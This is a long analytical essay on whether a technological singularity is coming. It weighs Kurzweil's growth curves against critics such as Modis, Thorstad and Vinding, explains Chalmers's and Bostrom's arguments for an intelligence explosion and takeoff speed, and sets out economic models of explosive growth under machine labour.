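Early on, a logistic curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. When the logistic has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the matching exponential is higher by a fraction p / (1 − p). At 13% of the ceiling the difference is 15%, which Modis considers large enough to tell the two apart. A quantity at that stage can still grow, but by less than eightfold.

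Kurzweil often speaks of the "knee" of an exponential, where growth that was hardly noticeable becomes explosive. Modis replies that exponentials have no knee, since the apparent knee moves when the graph's vertical scale changes. He reinterprets the knee as the moment when a growing quantity begins to affect society seriously, and from a few examples he places it at 7% to 13% of that quantity's ceiling. That would leave room for at most a 14-fold increase, far too little for a Singularity.

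This depends on knowing where the ceiling is, and Modis's own S-curves for world population show how hard that is. The curve he fits to data from 1900 onwards levels off below ten billion people. The curve he fits to the past two thousand years levels off at 1.75 trillion, around the year 2700, and he puts the uncertainty at up to 75% either way.

Kurzweil agrees that particular technologies follow S-curves, but argues that new technologies take over. Modis responds that a series of S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which levels off too. They agree that growth must end eventually, but Kurzweil puts the physical limits at least a century away. Nobody can tell which of them is right from the shape of the early curve.

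Modis's forecast for computer chips has fared badly on one measure. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a chip to grow less than eightfold before growth stopped. Tsu-Jae King Liu, dean of engineering at Berkeley and a member of Intel's board, told Becker that the number in the most advanced systems still doubles roughly every two years, partly because manufacturers now stack chips on top of one another. At that rate, the number grew about ninetyfold from 2012 to 2025. Kurzweil correctly predicted the move to three dimensions, but his prediction about nanotubes has not come true.

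But Liu also said that the cost per transistor has risen in the most recent generations, and Kurzweil's forecast is about cost. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, an essay in an online newsletter, Kurzweil's own data show that computing per dollar falls a hundredfold short of his target of about 10^16 operations a second. The essay's forecast for 2045 is 10^15 or 10^16, and 10^19 at most. Even 10^19 is more than 100,000 times below the curve Kurzweil published in 2001.

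The shortfall matters more for the 2045 date than for the 2029 date. AI companies spend billions of dollars on hardware, so they need not wait until a brain's worth of computing costs $1,000. Such spending cannot offset the shortfall for 2045, because Kurzweil calculated that date from the amount of computing that the world could afford.

In a 2011 article, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that the more scientists learn about something as complex as the brain, the more they find they still have to explain. They called this problem the complexity brake. Liu makes a similar point about chips, whose complexity rises exponentially as the technology advances.

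Becker cites economists at Stanford and MIT who found that the research effort behind Moore's law grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling every two years. If progress were proportional to research effort, it would have become 18 times faster. This is strong evidence that each doubling takes more work than the last, which Kurzweil's model leaves out. It isn't an exact test of his equations, because in his model the extra resources go into computers and not into research.

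Kurzweil argues that experts who stress complexity underestimate their future tools. In 1990, biochemists had just spent a year on one ten-thousandth of the human genome, and many doubted they could finish in fifteen years, but they did. He also thinks the underlying designs are often simple. He estimates that the genetic difference between chimpanzees and people is only a few hundred thousand bytes.

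The genome is a fair example of what faster tools can do, but sequencing it was a repetitive task. The neuroscientist David Linden objects that Kurzweil confuses collecting biological data with understanding them, and that understanding has grown much more slowly. This is a serious problem for the plan to copy the brain, but less of one for AI in general, because today's leading systems learned mostly from text and other data, without anyone having worked out how the brain learns.

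### Faith, hope and business

Objections to how Kurzweil presents the future are independent of the technical objections to his forecast. The usual complaint is that his presentation sounds like religion. The philosopher John Gray thinks the Singularity echoes apocalyptic myths in which a world-transforming event is about to interrupt history. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, describes it as a fusion of religion and love of technology, and repeats the old joke that it is "the rapture of the geeks". A column on Scientific American's former blog network, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, introduces Yudkowsky's beliefs about machines by comparing them with a geneticist's belief in the resurrection of Jesus.

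Such critics can cite much of what Kurzweil writes. He promises an end to death and a universe that "wakes up". He defines a "singularitarian" as someone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for his or her own life, and he says that this understanding changes one's view of life in general. He also suggests that evolution moves towards qualities that people ascribe to God in unlimited measure, such as knowledge, beauty and love.

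The resemblance to religion is real, but it doesn't make the prediction false. What believers hope to gain from the Singularity has no effect on whether computing gets cheaper or whether machines can do research. In his 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky complained that people who dismiss the Singularity as "geek religion" have often not taken in any of the arguments. The comparison does give some reason to treat the number of people who believe in the Singularity as weak evidence that it will happen, since people in many cultures have expected deliverance within their own lifetimes.

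A related objection is that Kurzweil mixes what he expects with what he wants. His father died of a heart attack in 1970, when Kurzweil was 22, and he has said that this loss led to his interest in the subject. He keeps fifty boxes of his father's letters, music and bills. He plans to have an AI combine them with DNA from the grave and the memories of people who knew his father, to create a version of him that Kurzweil can talk to. He also intends to leave instructions for a similar revival of himself in case he dies before 2029, with his frozen body as an additional source.

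This objection bears more on whether the forecast is true than the religious objection does, but only for parts of the forecast. Wishful thinking can influence the choices that the data leave open, such as which milestones to count, how large a change to call the Singularity, and how soon medicine will defeat ageing, but it cannot change recorded facts such as the price of a computer in 1950. The longevity dates are the most suspect because they depend least on measured trends and fall within the years that Kurzweil can hope to see.

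In his book, Kurzweil describes the coming era as "neither utopian nor dystopian", warns that it will also make people better at acting on their destructive inclinations, and devotes a chapter to its dangers. The book is still optimistic overall. He opens one section with Good's passage about the last invention people need ever make, but the quotation ends before Good's condition that the machine be docile.

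In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres grouped singularitarianism with transhumanism, effective altruism, longtermism and three other movements under the acronym TESCREAL. They trace this "bundle" to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that it drives the race to build artificial general intelligence. Promises of utopia and warnings of extinction, they say, both divert attention from harm that AI companies already do, for example to badly paid workers and to people whom biased systems misjudge. They prefer systems with a narrow, defined purpose, which engineers can test.

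Grba similarly argues that technology companies habitually overpromise, and that institutes studying the dangers of advanced AI help them by making speculation about it seem urgent. He also doubts that companies that have accumulated so much wealth and power would share the benefits of a Singularity with everyone else. Kurzweil's ideas do have support in the industry. Google helped fund Singularity University, which he co-founded in 2008, and Google co-founder Larry Page personally invited him to join the company.

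These are mostly objections to how people use the prediction. If a company exaggerates what its products will soon do, buyers and governments should discount what it says, and that applies to AI executives who make such forecasts today. But the same critics hold that warnings serve the industry as well as promises do. If so, the industry's interest doesn't show whether the warnings or the promises are true. Showing that talk of the future draws attention away from present harms would require evidence about how lawmakers, journalists and funders spend their time and money. Grba's doubt that the benefits will be shared is a prediction about politics, and it could be correct even if all of Kurzweil's dates were too.

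One of Grba's points concerns whether the technology is possible. Predictions of this kind usually assume that thinking is computation, so a machine could in principle do all of it. He cites scientists who regard intelligence and consciousness as evolved biological phenomena that cannot simply run on other hardware. The forecast would fail if they were right about intelligence. If they were right only about consciousness, machines could still design better machines, though people might have good reason not to upload themselves.

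The charge of wishful thinking also fits Kurzweil much better than the other main writers on the idea. Good said everything depended on keeping the machine under control, Vinge thought human extinction possible, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is largely about how such a machine could cause disaster and how people might prevent it. A critic therefore can't refute their arguments by explaining why Kurzweil is hopeful, though these writers could still be wrong, since people can be biased towards frightening stories as well as comforting ones.

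### Three schools and one word

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay sorts discussions of the singularity into three schools. Yudkowsky gives each a core claim, which is modest, and a strong claim, which goes much further:

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than people expect | Progress follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new inventions fairly precisely |
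| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict anything about the world after they arrive |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can make still smarter minds | Each improvement leads to more than one further improvement, and superintelligence follows rapidly |

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Extending Moore's law beyond the arrival of superhuman AI to describe 2099 contradicts Vinge's school, because it requires predicting what minds greater than ours will do. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion, because progress should speed up sharply once machines that think at the speed of transistors do the research. Vinge's strong claim also conflicts with Good's, because if nobody can predict anything about the world after superhuman minds arrive, nobody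 can predict that those minds will rapidly improve themselves.

Kurzweil's forecast doesn't match his own description of what superhuman machines could do. His 2001 essay imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than today's, for whom a year would be like a millennium. It also says that a computer which reaches human intelligence "will necessarily soar past it". Yet on his curve, computing per dollar doubles every ten months in 2029, when he expects human-level AI, and still takes eight months to double in 2045. He could reply that the curve already includes the help of better machines, but a curve fitted to the twentieth century includes only machines that assist human designers, not machines that replace them.

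Yudkowsky's objection therefore bears on whether the prediction is true, at least for anyone who asserts all three strong claims together. The complaint that the word has too many meanings is partly about clarity, but also about whether a forecast can be proved wrong. The 2029 forecast names a test that a machine can fail, though people will argue about how strict the test should be. For 2045, Kurzweil predicts a "profound and disruptive transformation in human capability", a description that a generous judge could apply to many years. The billionfold increase in computing capacity is far easier to check.

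Bostrom stopped using the word "singularity" in 2014, partly because of this confusion and partly because of its techno-utopian associations, which he found almost millenarian. He wrote of "superintelligence" and an "intelligence explosion" instead. The change did not weaken his argument because, unlike Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity in 2045, it does not depend on extrapolating a growth curve.

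## Bostrom's argument for a fast takeoff and its critics

The philosopher David Chalmers asks whether a machine slightly more intelligent than people would lead to one far more intelligent, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks how long that would take. Neither relies on the record of economic growth. Both answers depend on how hard it is to improve a mind that is already very intelligent, and there is little direct evidence about that.

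### Chalmers's premises

In his 2010 paper, Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine. An AI is at least as intelligent as an average person, and an AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. An AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument is then:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
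3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Every step also assumes that there is no "defeater", Chalmers's word for anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build others, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a ban on research. If governments banned the research and superintelligence never arrived, that would not refute the argument.

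Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would be an AI. He avoids disputes about machine consciousness by judging intelligence only by behaviour. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he gave it a better than even chance by 2100. He distrusted forecasts based on hardware because he thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms.

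The third premise holds only if each improvement puts the next one within reach, an assumption Good left unstated. In Chalmers's version, the proportionality thesis, a gain in intelligence always yields a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, it can build one 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. After 73 such generations, intelligence has grown a thousandfold. Chalmers accepts that the thesis might fail. If the gains halved each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, an infinite number of generations would add only about 21%.

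The thesis is about how far improvement goes, so its speed requires a separate assumption. If each generation takes two years, 73 of them take 146 years, which is too long for "soon after". For all 73 to fit into thirty years, each would have to take about five months. Chalmers therefore considers adding a "speed explosion", in which each generation also thinks twice as fast as the one before, so each round takes half as long and all of them fit within four years. He doesn't expect speed or intelligence to become infinite, since physics limits both, but he thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near those limits.

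His evidence for proportionality is weak. He observes that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was enough for Turing to design a computer when the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Thorstad adds that it is an example of skill at design, which is not the same as intelligence, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still could not have designed a computer. Both replies are right, so the thesis remains an assumption that needs testing.

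### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* expresses the problem as a fraction:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, weighted by the quality of that effort. It can come from the system's developers, the rest of the world or the system itself. Recalcitrance is the amount of such effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, points out that the equation is true by definition. Any prediction therefore needs further claims about how the two quantities change.

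Suppose the system does all its own improving, so that optimization power is proportional to its intelligence, I. With recalcitrance R and a constant c,

dI/dt = c · I / R.

Three assumptions about R give three kinds of growth:

- If R is constant, dI/dt is proportional to I, and growth is exponential.
- If R falls as 1/I, dI/dt is proportional to I². This is a hyperbola with B equal to 1, so there is a finite-time singularity.
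- If R rises in proportion to I, the two cancel. dI/dt is constant, and intelligence grows in a straight line.

If all three start at an intelligence of 1 and at first gain one unit a year, they develop as follows:

| Time | R constant | R falls as 1/I | R rises with I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.6 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 11 months | 2.5 | 12 | 1.9 |
| 1 year | 2.7 | infinite | 2 |
| 10 years | 22,000 | – | 11 |

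A thousandfold gain takes 999 years in the linear case, about seven years in the exponential case, and about nine hours less than one year in the hyperbolic case. Self-improvement that starts at the same speed could therefore be a historic event or a minor one, depending on R.

In Bostrom's own example, people also help improve the system. He supposes that their roughly constant effort has been doubling its capacity every 18 months, about as fast as Moore's law and better software combined. Constant effort then produces larger and larger absolute gains, so recalcitrance has been falling as 1/I. He then adds the system's own effort, starting from the point where it equals that of the people. If the people carry on as before, capacity next doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite 18 months after that starting point.

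That is exactly one of the old doubling times, whatever the starting value. If people had been doubling the system's capacity every five years before machines took over, the explosion would take five years. In this model, an explosion within days would require capacity that was already doubling within days, or recalcitrance that fell much more steeply.

### The crossover and the length of the takeoff

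Bostrom expects a system to reach human level first and then a point he calls the crossover, when its own work becomes the main source of its improvement. It would then match the combined intellect of humanity and finally reach strong superintelligence. The takeoff, from human level to superintelligence, is slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes, hours or days. His 18-month example is therefore moderate. In a slow takeoff, governments would have time to pass laws and found institutions, while in a fast one people could rely only on preparations they had already made. Bostrom thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is likely but doesn't rule out a slow one.

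He expects optimization power to rise, because a machine near human level would attract money and talent, and after the crossover its own growing ability would add more. He also gives several reasons why recalcitrance might be low:

- Developers might lack only one key insight, with everything else already in place.
- A system that could read quickly might absorb the contents of the internet and become much more capable.
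- A project could buy many times more hardware.
- If the first human-level machine were a brain emulation, its makers could start improving software instead of scanning brains, which is slower and needs costly equipment.

The reading and hardware arguments work only if nobody has used these resources before the machine reaches human level. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* asked why a human-level machine would not already have read most of the internet. This was a good objection, because language models were learning from a large part of the internet's text while they were still far below human level at most tasks, and their developers were already buying enormous amounts of hardware.

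The crossover may also be far above human level. *Superintelligence 6* illustrates this with Google. If Google makes searching 10% faster and its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, the improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement comes only 1.0005 times as fast. A product can be extremely useful to its makers and still contribute almost nothing to its own development. *Superintelligence 6* identifies this as the weak point of the chapter. Bostrom's argument requires either explosive progress before the crossover or a crossover close to human level, and he establishes neither.

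Rising investment also may not speed up progress. Government funding for renewable energy research jumped around 1980, after the oil crisis, but several measures of progress in the technology followed nearly straight lines throughout. *Superintelligence 6* offers this as a single example, which its author chose before knowing how it would turn out.

### What the evolution of the brain suggests

Yudkowsky estimates recalcitrance from natural selection, the only process known to have raised a mind from the level of an ape to that of a human. If intelligence became steeply harder to improve, each later step should have taken much longer than the one before. By his rough dating, evolution took 3.2 million years to get from Australopithecus, an early upright relative of humans, to Homo erectus, and only 1.8 million more to reach modern humans. Brain size grew at a steady or slightly increasing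 rate.

In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance is constant when steady outside effort produces steady gains. Growth then becomes exponential once the improved mind takes over the work. The fossils therefore support an outcome between explosion and fizzle, but they don't show how long each doubling would take. Yudkowsky expects much faster growth than this, partly because engineers can do things that evolution cannot. For example, evolution has hardly ever produced a freely rotating wheel, because a half-finished wheel is useless to an animal.

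Selection for intelligence may have become far stronger over time, hiding the rising difficulty. Yudkowsky replies with a result from genetics. A mutation that raises an animal's fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the population, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so, where N is the population size. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance and takes 875 generations. If the advantage is a hundred times smaller, the chance falls to 0.06% and the time rises to 87,500 generations, or about two million years. If the benefit of each improvement had shrunk that much, brains would almost have stopped evolving.

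That is a good argument about fitness, but fitness is not the same as intelligence. If being slightly cleverer than one's rivals brought many more children, tiny gains in intelligence could still have spread quickly. Yudkowsky accepts that this may have happened to some degree through competition for mates. Nobody has a measure of intelligence that applies to both fossil species and computer programs, so the evidence is only suggestive.

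### Can growth curves survive a change of mind?

Yudkowsky also argues that the growth rates human brains have achieved cannot be extrapolated to other minds. He once asked Kurzweil why his graph showed computing power growing at the same rate even after computers had become a billion times as powerful as a brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines would keep Moore's law going. Yudkowsky thinks this reverses cause and effect, because engineers produce Moore's law and faster engineers should speed it up.

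Signals in the brain travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, so he considers minds a million times faster than ours physically possible. Such a mind could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and the years from the birth of Socrates to the death of Turing would pass in about 21 hours. It would be strange if these minds still took 18 months to design the next generation of chips, although any experiments and factories they needed would not speed up as much.

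The economist Robert Lucas made a similar argument in 1976 about inflation and unemployment. Economists had found that one fell when the other rose, but when governments tried to exploit this relation, people changed their expectations and the relation shifted. Lucas concluded that to predict what happens when the cause of a pattern changes, forecasters should model the cause. Yudkowsky sees the human brain as the cause that has stayed fixed throughout economic history.

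Hanson replies that people who forecast from the details of a case usually do worse than people who look at how similar cases turned out. He also distrusts new concepts, such as returns on cognitive reinvestment, that nobody has tested on familiar problems. Yudkowsky agrees that comparison works well for forecasting this year's Christmas shopping, which resembles last year's, but objects that people choose different comparisons for the singularity. Kurzweil uses Moore's law, Hanson uses the arrival of farming and industry, and a participant in an online debate used past beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which came true.

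Yudkowsky's argument is a convincing reason not to treat past growth rates as a ceiling, but it does not provide an alternative estimate. He concedes that his model makes only vague, qualitative predictions.

### Hanson: no single project can outrun the world

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about fast takeoff in 2008 on the blog they then shared, and later in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Both expect machines to become better than people at almost every mental task, and Hanson himself forecasts an economy that doubles in weeks. But he rejects what he calls a local explosion, in which one project with a tiny share of the world's resources goes within weeks from being weaker than a single person to being stronger than everyone else combined. When he reviewed Bostrom's book in 2014, he complained that Bostrom had assumed such an explosion without arguing for it.

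In Hanson's view, "intelligence" means being good at many mental tasks, each of which draws on many specialised parts. Being much better across the board would require better versions of thousands of parts, more than one project could invent. He compares the idea to someone in the year 1000 hearing that "industry" is coming and imagining that a blacksmith will forge one, when industry actually took thousands of inventions in thousands of places. Nor, he argues, would using better software to write still better software put a single project far ahead, because better software would help its competitors do the same. A project could keep its discoveries secret, but it would then give up the income from selling them.

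Hanson disputes the assumption that the crossover happens inside one project. Before the crossover, most of the effort comes from the rest of the world, and the project has to outdo all of it. If he is right, an intelligence explosion could still happen quickly, but it would happen throughout the economy, with no single winner.

Yudkowsky answers that innovators keep pace with one another only when their discoveries spread. China can grow faster than Australia because it can import existing knowledge. Chimpanzees could not import human genes, so our ancestors kept moving ahead of them. AI projects would resemble species more than countries if their systems differed too much internally to use one another's improvements and the leading projects kept their methods secret. He also thinks the rest of the world is a weaker competitor than it looks. Most people are not scientists, most scientists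 do not work on AI, and they all sleep, spend decades in education and communicate slowly through speech. He expects better minds to matter more than additional ones, since no number of chimpanzees could do a human researcher's job.

One could settle this by looking at whether the leading project's advantage grows over time and how easily others can copy its improvements. Developments since the debate count against both sides. Large language models perform a huge range of tasks with one trained network and one general method, which fits badly with Hanson's picture of thousands of separately improved parts. But these models required vast resources, and several companies have repeatedly built similar systems within months of one another, as Hanson would expect. That pattern could change if AI systems began to do most of the research and their owners stopped releasing the results.

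### Thorstad: difficulty, bottlenecks and limits

Thorstad grants that machines may reach human-level intelligence but denies that rapid growth would follow. He begins with the burden of proof, arguing that a claim this extraordinary deserves very low credence without excellent evidence. AI researchers are more open to the claim than he is. In a 2016 survey he cites, the median respondent gave a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI. The survey shows that researchers take the claim seriously, but their opinion is no substitute for evidence, and Thorstad's other objections give specific reasons to doubt the claim.

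One objection to a fast takeoff is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research with fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded over forty new drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it yielded less than one. He argues that the difficulty comes from the research problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with machines won't remove it. Defenders of a fast takeoff can accept this and reply that machine researchers would also grow in number and ability. A fast takeoff would then depend on whether research effort grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

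Thorstad thinks the history of computer chips is evidence against Bostrom's argument. Bostrom assumed that constant effort produced steady doublings, but chip research rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad infers that recalcitrance has been rising. The effort needed for each doubling did rise, but Bostrom's recalcitrance is the effort needed for each additional unit. The number of transistors on a chip grew about 3-million-fold over those 43 years, so the effort needed to add one more fell by a factor of about 165,000. If intelligence were proportional to the number of transistors, recalcitrance would have fallen roughly as I^(−0.8) instead of I^(−1), and a system that improved itself would still reach infinite intelligence in finite time.

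Thorstad argues more convincingly that intelligence is not proportional to the number of transistors. That number grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and nobody thinks computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. If those gains measure intelligence, recalcitrance has been rising.

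However, a linear gain in chess rating can be larger than it looks, because the ratings are logarithmic. Each additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten. Whether computers have improved linearly or exponentially at chess therefore depends on the scale. For an intelligence explosion, the relevant scale is how much research a system can do, because only that feeds back into further improvement. The decisive evidence would be how much additional research it takes to double the research ability of AI systems. Economists have begun to measure something close to this for AI software.

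Thorstad also objects that bottlenecks would limit the speedup. If machines can do nine-tenths of a process instantly but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. Building power stations, mines and chip factories will remain slow. Yudkowsky replies that an intelligent system looks for ways around an obstacle, starting with its own code and rented computers. How far it could get that way is unknown, since testing new AI software also takes a lot of computing.

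Thorstad's weakest objection is his appeal to physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, so miniaturisation must end soon. But a limit stops an intelligence explosion only if it lies close to human level. Yudkowsky estimates that each operation in the brain gives off about a million times as much heat as physics requires, which suggests that the physical limits lie far above human level. The limits of today's chips could slow a takeoff, but they do not show that superintelligence is impossible.

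### Vinding: intelligence is one input among many

The philosopher Magnus Vinding questions whether more intelligence would lead to much faster progress. He separates two meanings of "intelligence". The first is what an individual mind can do, such as reasoning and remembering. The second is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, such as putting a spacecraft on the Moon, which also takes mines, factories, instruments and the cooperation of many people. He thinks people who argue for an explosion move too easily from the first meaning to the second.

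Vinding's evidence is that human brains have hardly changed in 20,000 years, and some earlier groups may even have had larger ones. Nearly everything people have gained since then came from better tools and accumulated culture. Civilisation has long been improving itself, as each generation of tools helps to make the next. Computers have also been superhuman at arithmetic and memory for decades, yet world growth fell from over 5% a year in the 1960s to around 3% in the 2010s. Many important machines also have little room for improvement. Electric motors, for example, are already about 90% efficient. Vinding considers each of these facts weak evidence but finds them persuasive together.

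He disputes Bostrom's assumption about the top half of the fraction, that a more intelligent system brings proportionally more optimization power. Yudkowsky's argument about fixed causes is a reply to part of this. If brains stayed the same for 20,000 years, the record of what people achieved with tools and culture doesn't show what would happen if brains improved. The comparison with chimpanzees, whose brains do differ from ours, favours Yudkowsky, though less clearly than he suggests. Vinding and Hanson both think it was mainly the ability to pass on and accumulate learning that set humans apart. If most of our advantage came from culture, which a machine can already learn from our books, the machine would gain less from a better brain.

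Bottlenecks also make the lack of acceleration so far weaker evidence than it seems. If machines do a share of the work instantly and people do the rest at the old speed, progress is twice as fast when the share is 50%, ten times as fast at 90% and a hundred times as fast at 99%. Machines surpassing people at arithmetic would then make little difference, and most of the speedup would come from automating the last few tasks. Vinding considers a version of this reply, in which growth takes off once machines surpass people at particular skills such as planning or programming. He doubts it because he expects the remaining bottlenecks to be physical, so better thinking wouldn't remove them.

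His objection is therefore stronger against a rapid explosion of the whole economy than against one confined to software, where mines and motors matter only indirectly. If AI systems took over almost all the thinking in AI research but progress barely sped up, because experiments still needed the same computers and time, he would be largely right. Progress many times faster on the same hardware would instead show that human thought had been the main bottleneck, at least in that field.

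## Explosive economic growth: what happens if machines replace labour

Economists can study how machines would affect growth without settling how intelligent the machines might become, because their models already describe how labour, equipment and research produce output. In these models, the effect depends on which work machines can do and how cheaply. In a 2021 report for Coefficient Giving, the researcher Tom Davidson asked whether explosive growth, which he defined as gross world product growing by more than 30% a year, could occur before 2100.

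In a summary for Open Philanthropy, as it was then called, he described what growth ten times as fast as today's would mean. Britain and the United States took 70 years, from 1880 to 1950, to electrify their factories and homes. At ten times the pace, it would have taken seven. The first commercial mobile phone went on sale in 1983 for about $10,000 and allowed half an hour of calls. Going from that phone to 3.5 billion smartphone users would have taken four years instead of 38.

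Growth of 30% a year, Davidson's threshold, doubles the economy every 2.6 years. Hanson's two-week doubling is nearly 70 times as fast, so an argument that growth will reach that threshold may give no support to Hanson's figure.

### Davidson's three arguments

One of Davidson's arguments doesn't depend on a theory of growth. Growth is perhaps 100 times as fast as it was in early human history, and nobody fully understands why, so he thinks 120 years of steady growth is too short a period to rule out another rise. Growth also seems to have increased between 10,000 BCE and AD 1, then slowed for a thousand years before picking up again.

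Davidson also appeals to the feedback loop between people and ideas that would explain the hyperbolic curve. He thinks this loop broke around 1880 as birth rates fell. AI could restore it, because new ideas would lead to better software, better chips and more money for computers, and so to more AI systems that produce ideas. He admits that most papers on very long-run growth instead describe a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution, such as a switch to methods that need less land. Those theories give less reason to expect AI to speed up growth.

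His remaining argument uses only models that economists built to explain growth since 1900, so Garfinkel's doubts about ancient data do not apply to it. Davidson imagines giving a billion excellent laptops to the workers who would gain most from them, which raises output. A second billion still helps a little, but after ten billion another laptop is almost worthless because nobody is free to use it. If AI systems could use the laptops as well as people do, there would be no shortage of users, and many standard models would then predict explosive growth.

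Davidson put the probability of explosive growth this century at 10% or more. He gave roughly a 30%-plus chance that human-level AI would arrive in time, and roughly a one-in-three chance or higher that explosive growth would follow if it did. The 30% estimate reflected his judgement about AI in 2021. Someone who now considers human-level AI almost certain this century, but keeps his other estimate, would put the probability of explosive growth at about one in three. Davidson also saw at least a 25% chance of a slowdown in which the economy doubles only every 50 years or so by 2100.

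Other economists were far more sceptical. In a survey Davidson cites, every expert thought it 90% likely that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. He gives this result somewhat less weight because the experts rated their own expertise at six out of ten, saw growth data only for the twentieth century, and did not have to consider extreme outcomes. The survey also did not raise the subject of AI.

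Several later papers take the possibility of explosive growth seriously. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), a much more cautious study by the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, lists some of them, including a 2023 paper by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. The equation for ideas used below also comes from Jones and Tonetti's study.

### From output to machines to ideas

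Economists often write output as

Y = A · K^a · L^(1−a),

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and other equipment), L is labour and A is the level of technology. The exponent a is about one third. Twice as much capital then raises output by only 26%, because the same people have to work all the machines. If machines can do everything that people do, labour no longer holds them back, and growth feeds on itself as follows:

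1. Society invests a share s of its output in new machines, while a fraction δ of the old ones wears out each year, so dK/dt = sY − δK.
2. The machines do all the work, so output is simply Y = A · K, and twice as many machines produce twice as much.
3. Another share of output, R, pays for research, which machines also do. New ideas arrive at the rate dA/dt = q · R^λ · A^φ.
4. Better technology makes every machine more productive, including the machines that make machines, and the process starts again with more output.

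In step 3, q is a constant, and λ is below one if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ determines whether past ideas make new ones easier or harder to find. Jones and Tonetti set λ to 1 and φ to −2, so ideas become much harder to find. Each time technology doubles, keeping its annual growth rate constant takes eight times as much research.

That isn't enough to stop an explosion. Capital in this economy grows at the rate sA − δ, so every improvement in technology raises the growth rate permanently, and a growing economy can fund ever more research. With Jones and Tonetti's two exponents and no depreciation, output eventually follows a hyperbola with B equal to one quarter. The time left until output becomes infinite is four divided by the current growth rate. An economy growing at 30% a year would reach infinite output in 13 years, and a two-week doubling eleven and a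 half weeks before then.

Thorstad's point that good ideas become harder to find therefore does not by itself answer the economic argument. A critic has to argue either that machines could not do every necessary task or that new machines could not start work as quickly as they do in the equations.

### Hanson's machine workers

Hanson (1998) announced a more conservative model of what happens when machines replace workers in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*. In the full paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, he left the research loop out of his main calculation. He assumed instead that general technology improves by 1% a year and the price of computers halves every two years, however fast the economy grows.

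His production function is

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ,

where M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. Each exponent gives the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. Labour L is the sum of human workers and machines intelligent enough to replace them. Such machines are at first too expensive to build. Once they are worth building, they multiply until the growth of labour depends on the price of computers and no longer on the human birth rate. Steady growth is then

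(growth of A + human exponent × population growth + computer exponent × fall in computer prices) / (1 − β − computer exponent).

With β at 0.5 and a human population that grows by 1.5% a year, Hanson's figures work out as follows:

| | People do the work | Machines do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Human exponent | 0.25 | 0 |
| Computer exponent | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Top of the fraction | 2.1% | 10.4% |
| Bottom of the fraction | 0.48 | 0.23 |
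| Growth rate | 4.3% | 45% |
| Doubling time | 16 years | 18 months |

The numerator becomes five times as large because the main source of labour is now a product whose price halves every two years, a continuously compounded fall of 35% a year. The denominator halves because output can be used to buy labour as well as equipment. Hanson's 45% growth rate is also continuously compounded, so the economy would be 57% larger after a full year.

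The result depends heavily on the exponents. When Hanson raised all of them by 20%, while keeping growth before the change the same, the new doubling time fell below six months. Raising them by 29% gives the two-week doubling time, but this is just below the 30% increase at which steady growth becomes impossible and the growth rate rises without limit. Growth would be slower if people kept some jobs because customers wanted a human being. If the human exponent fell to 0.05 instead of zero, the economy would double every 27 months.

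Hanson also tried a version of the model in which technology improves with production experience. In that version, lowering the human exponent from 0.25 to 0.24 is enough to turn steady growth into ever-accelerating growth. A model this sensitive is a poor basis for a forecast, and Hanson returned to fixed rates of improvement.

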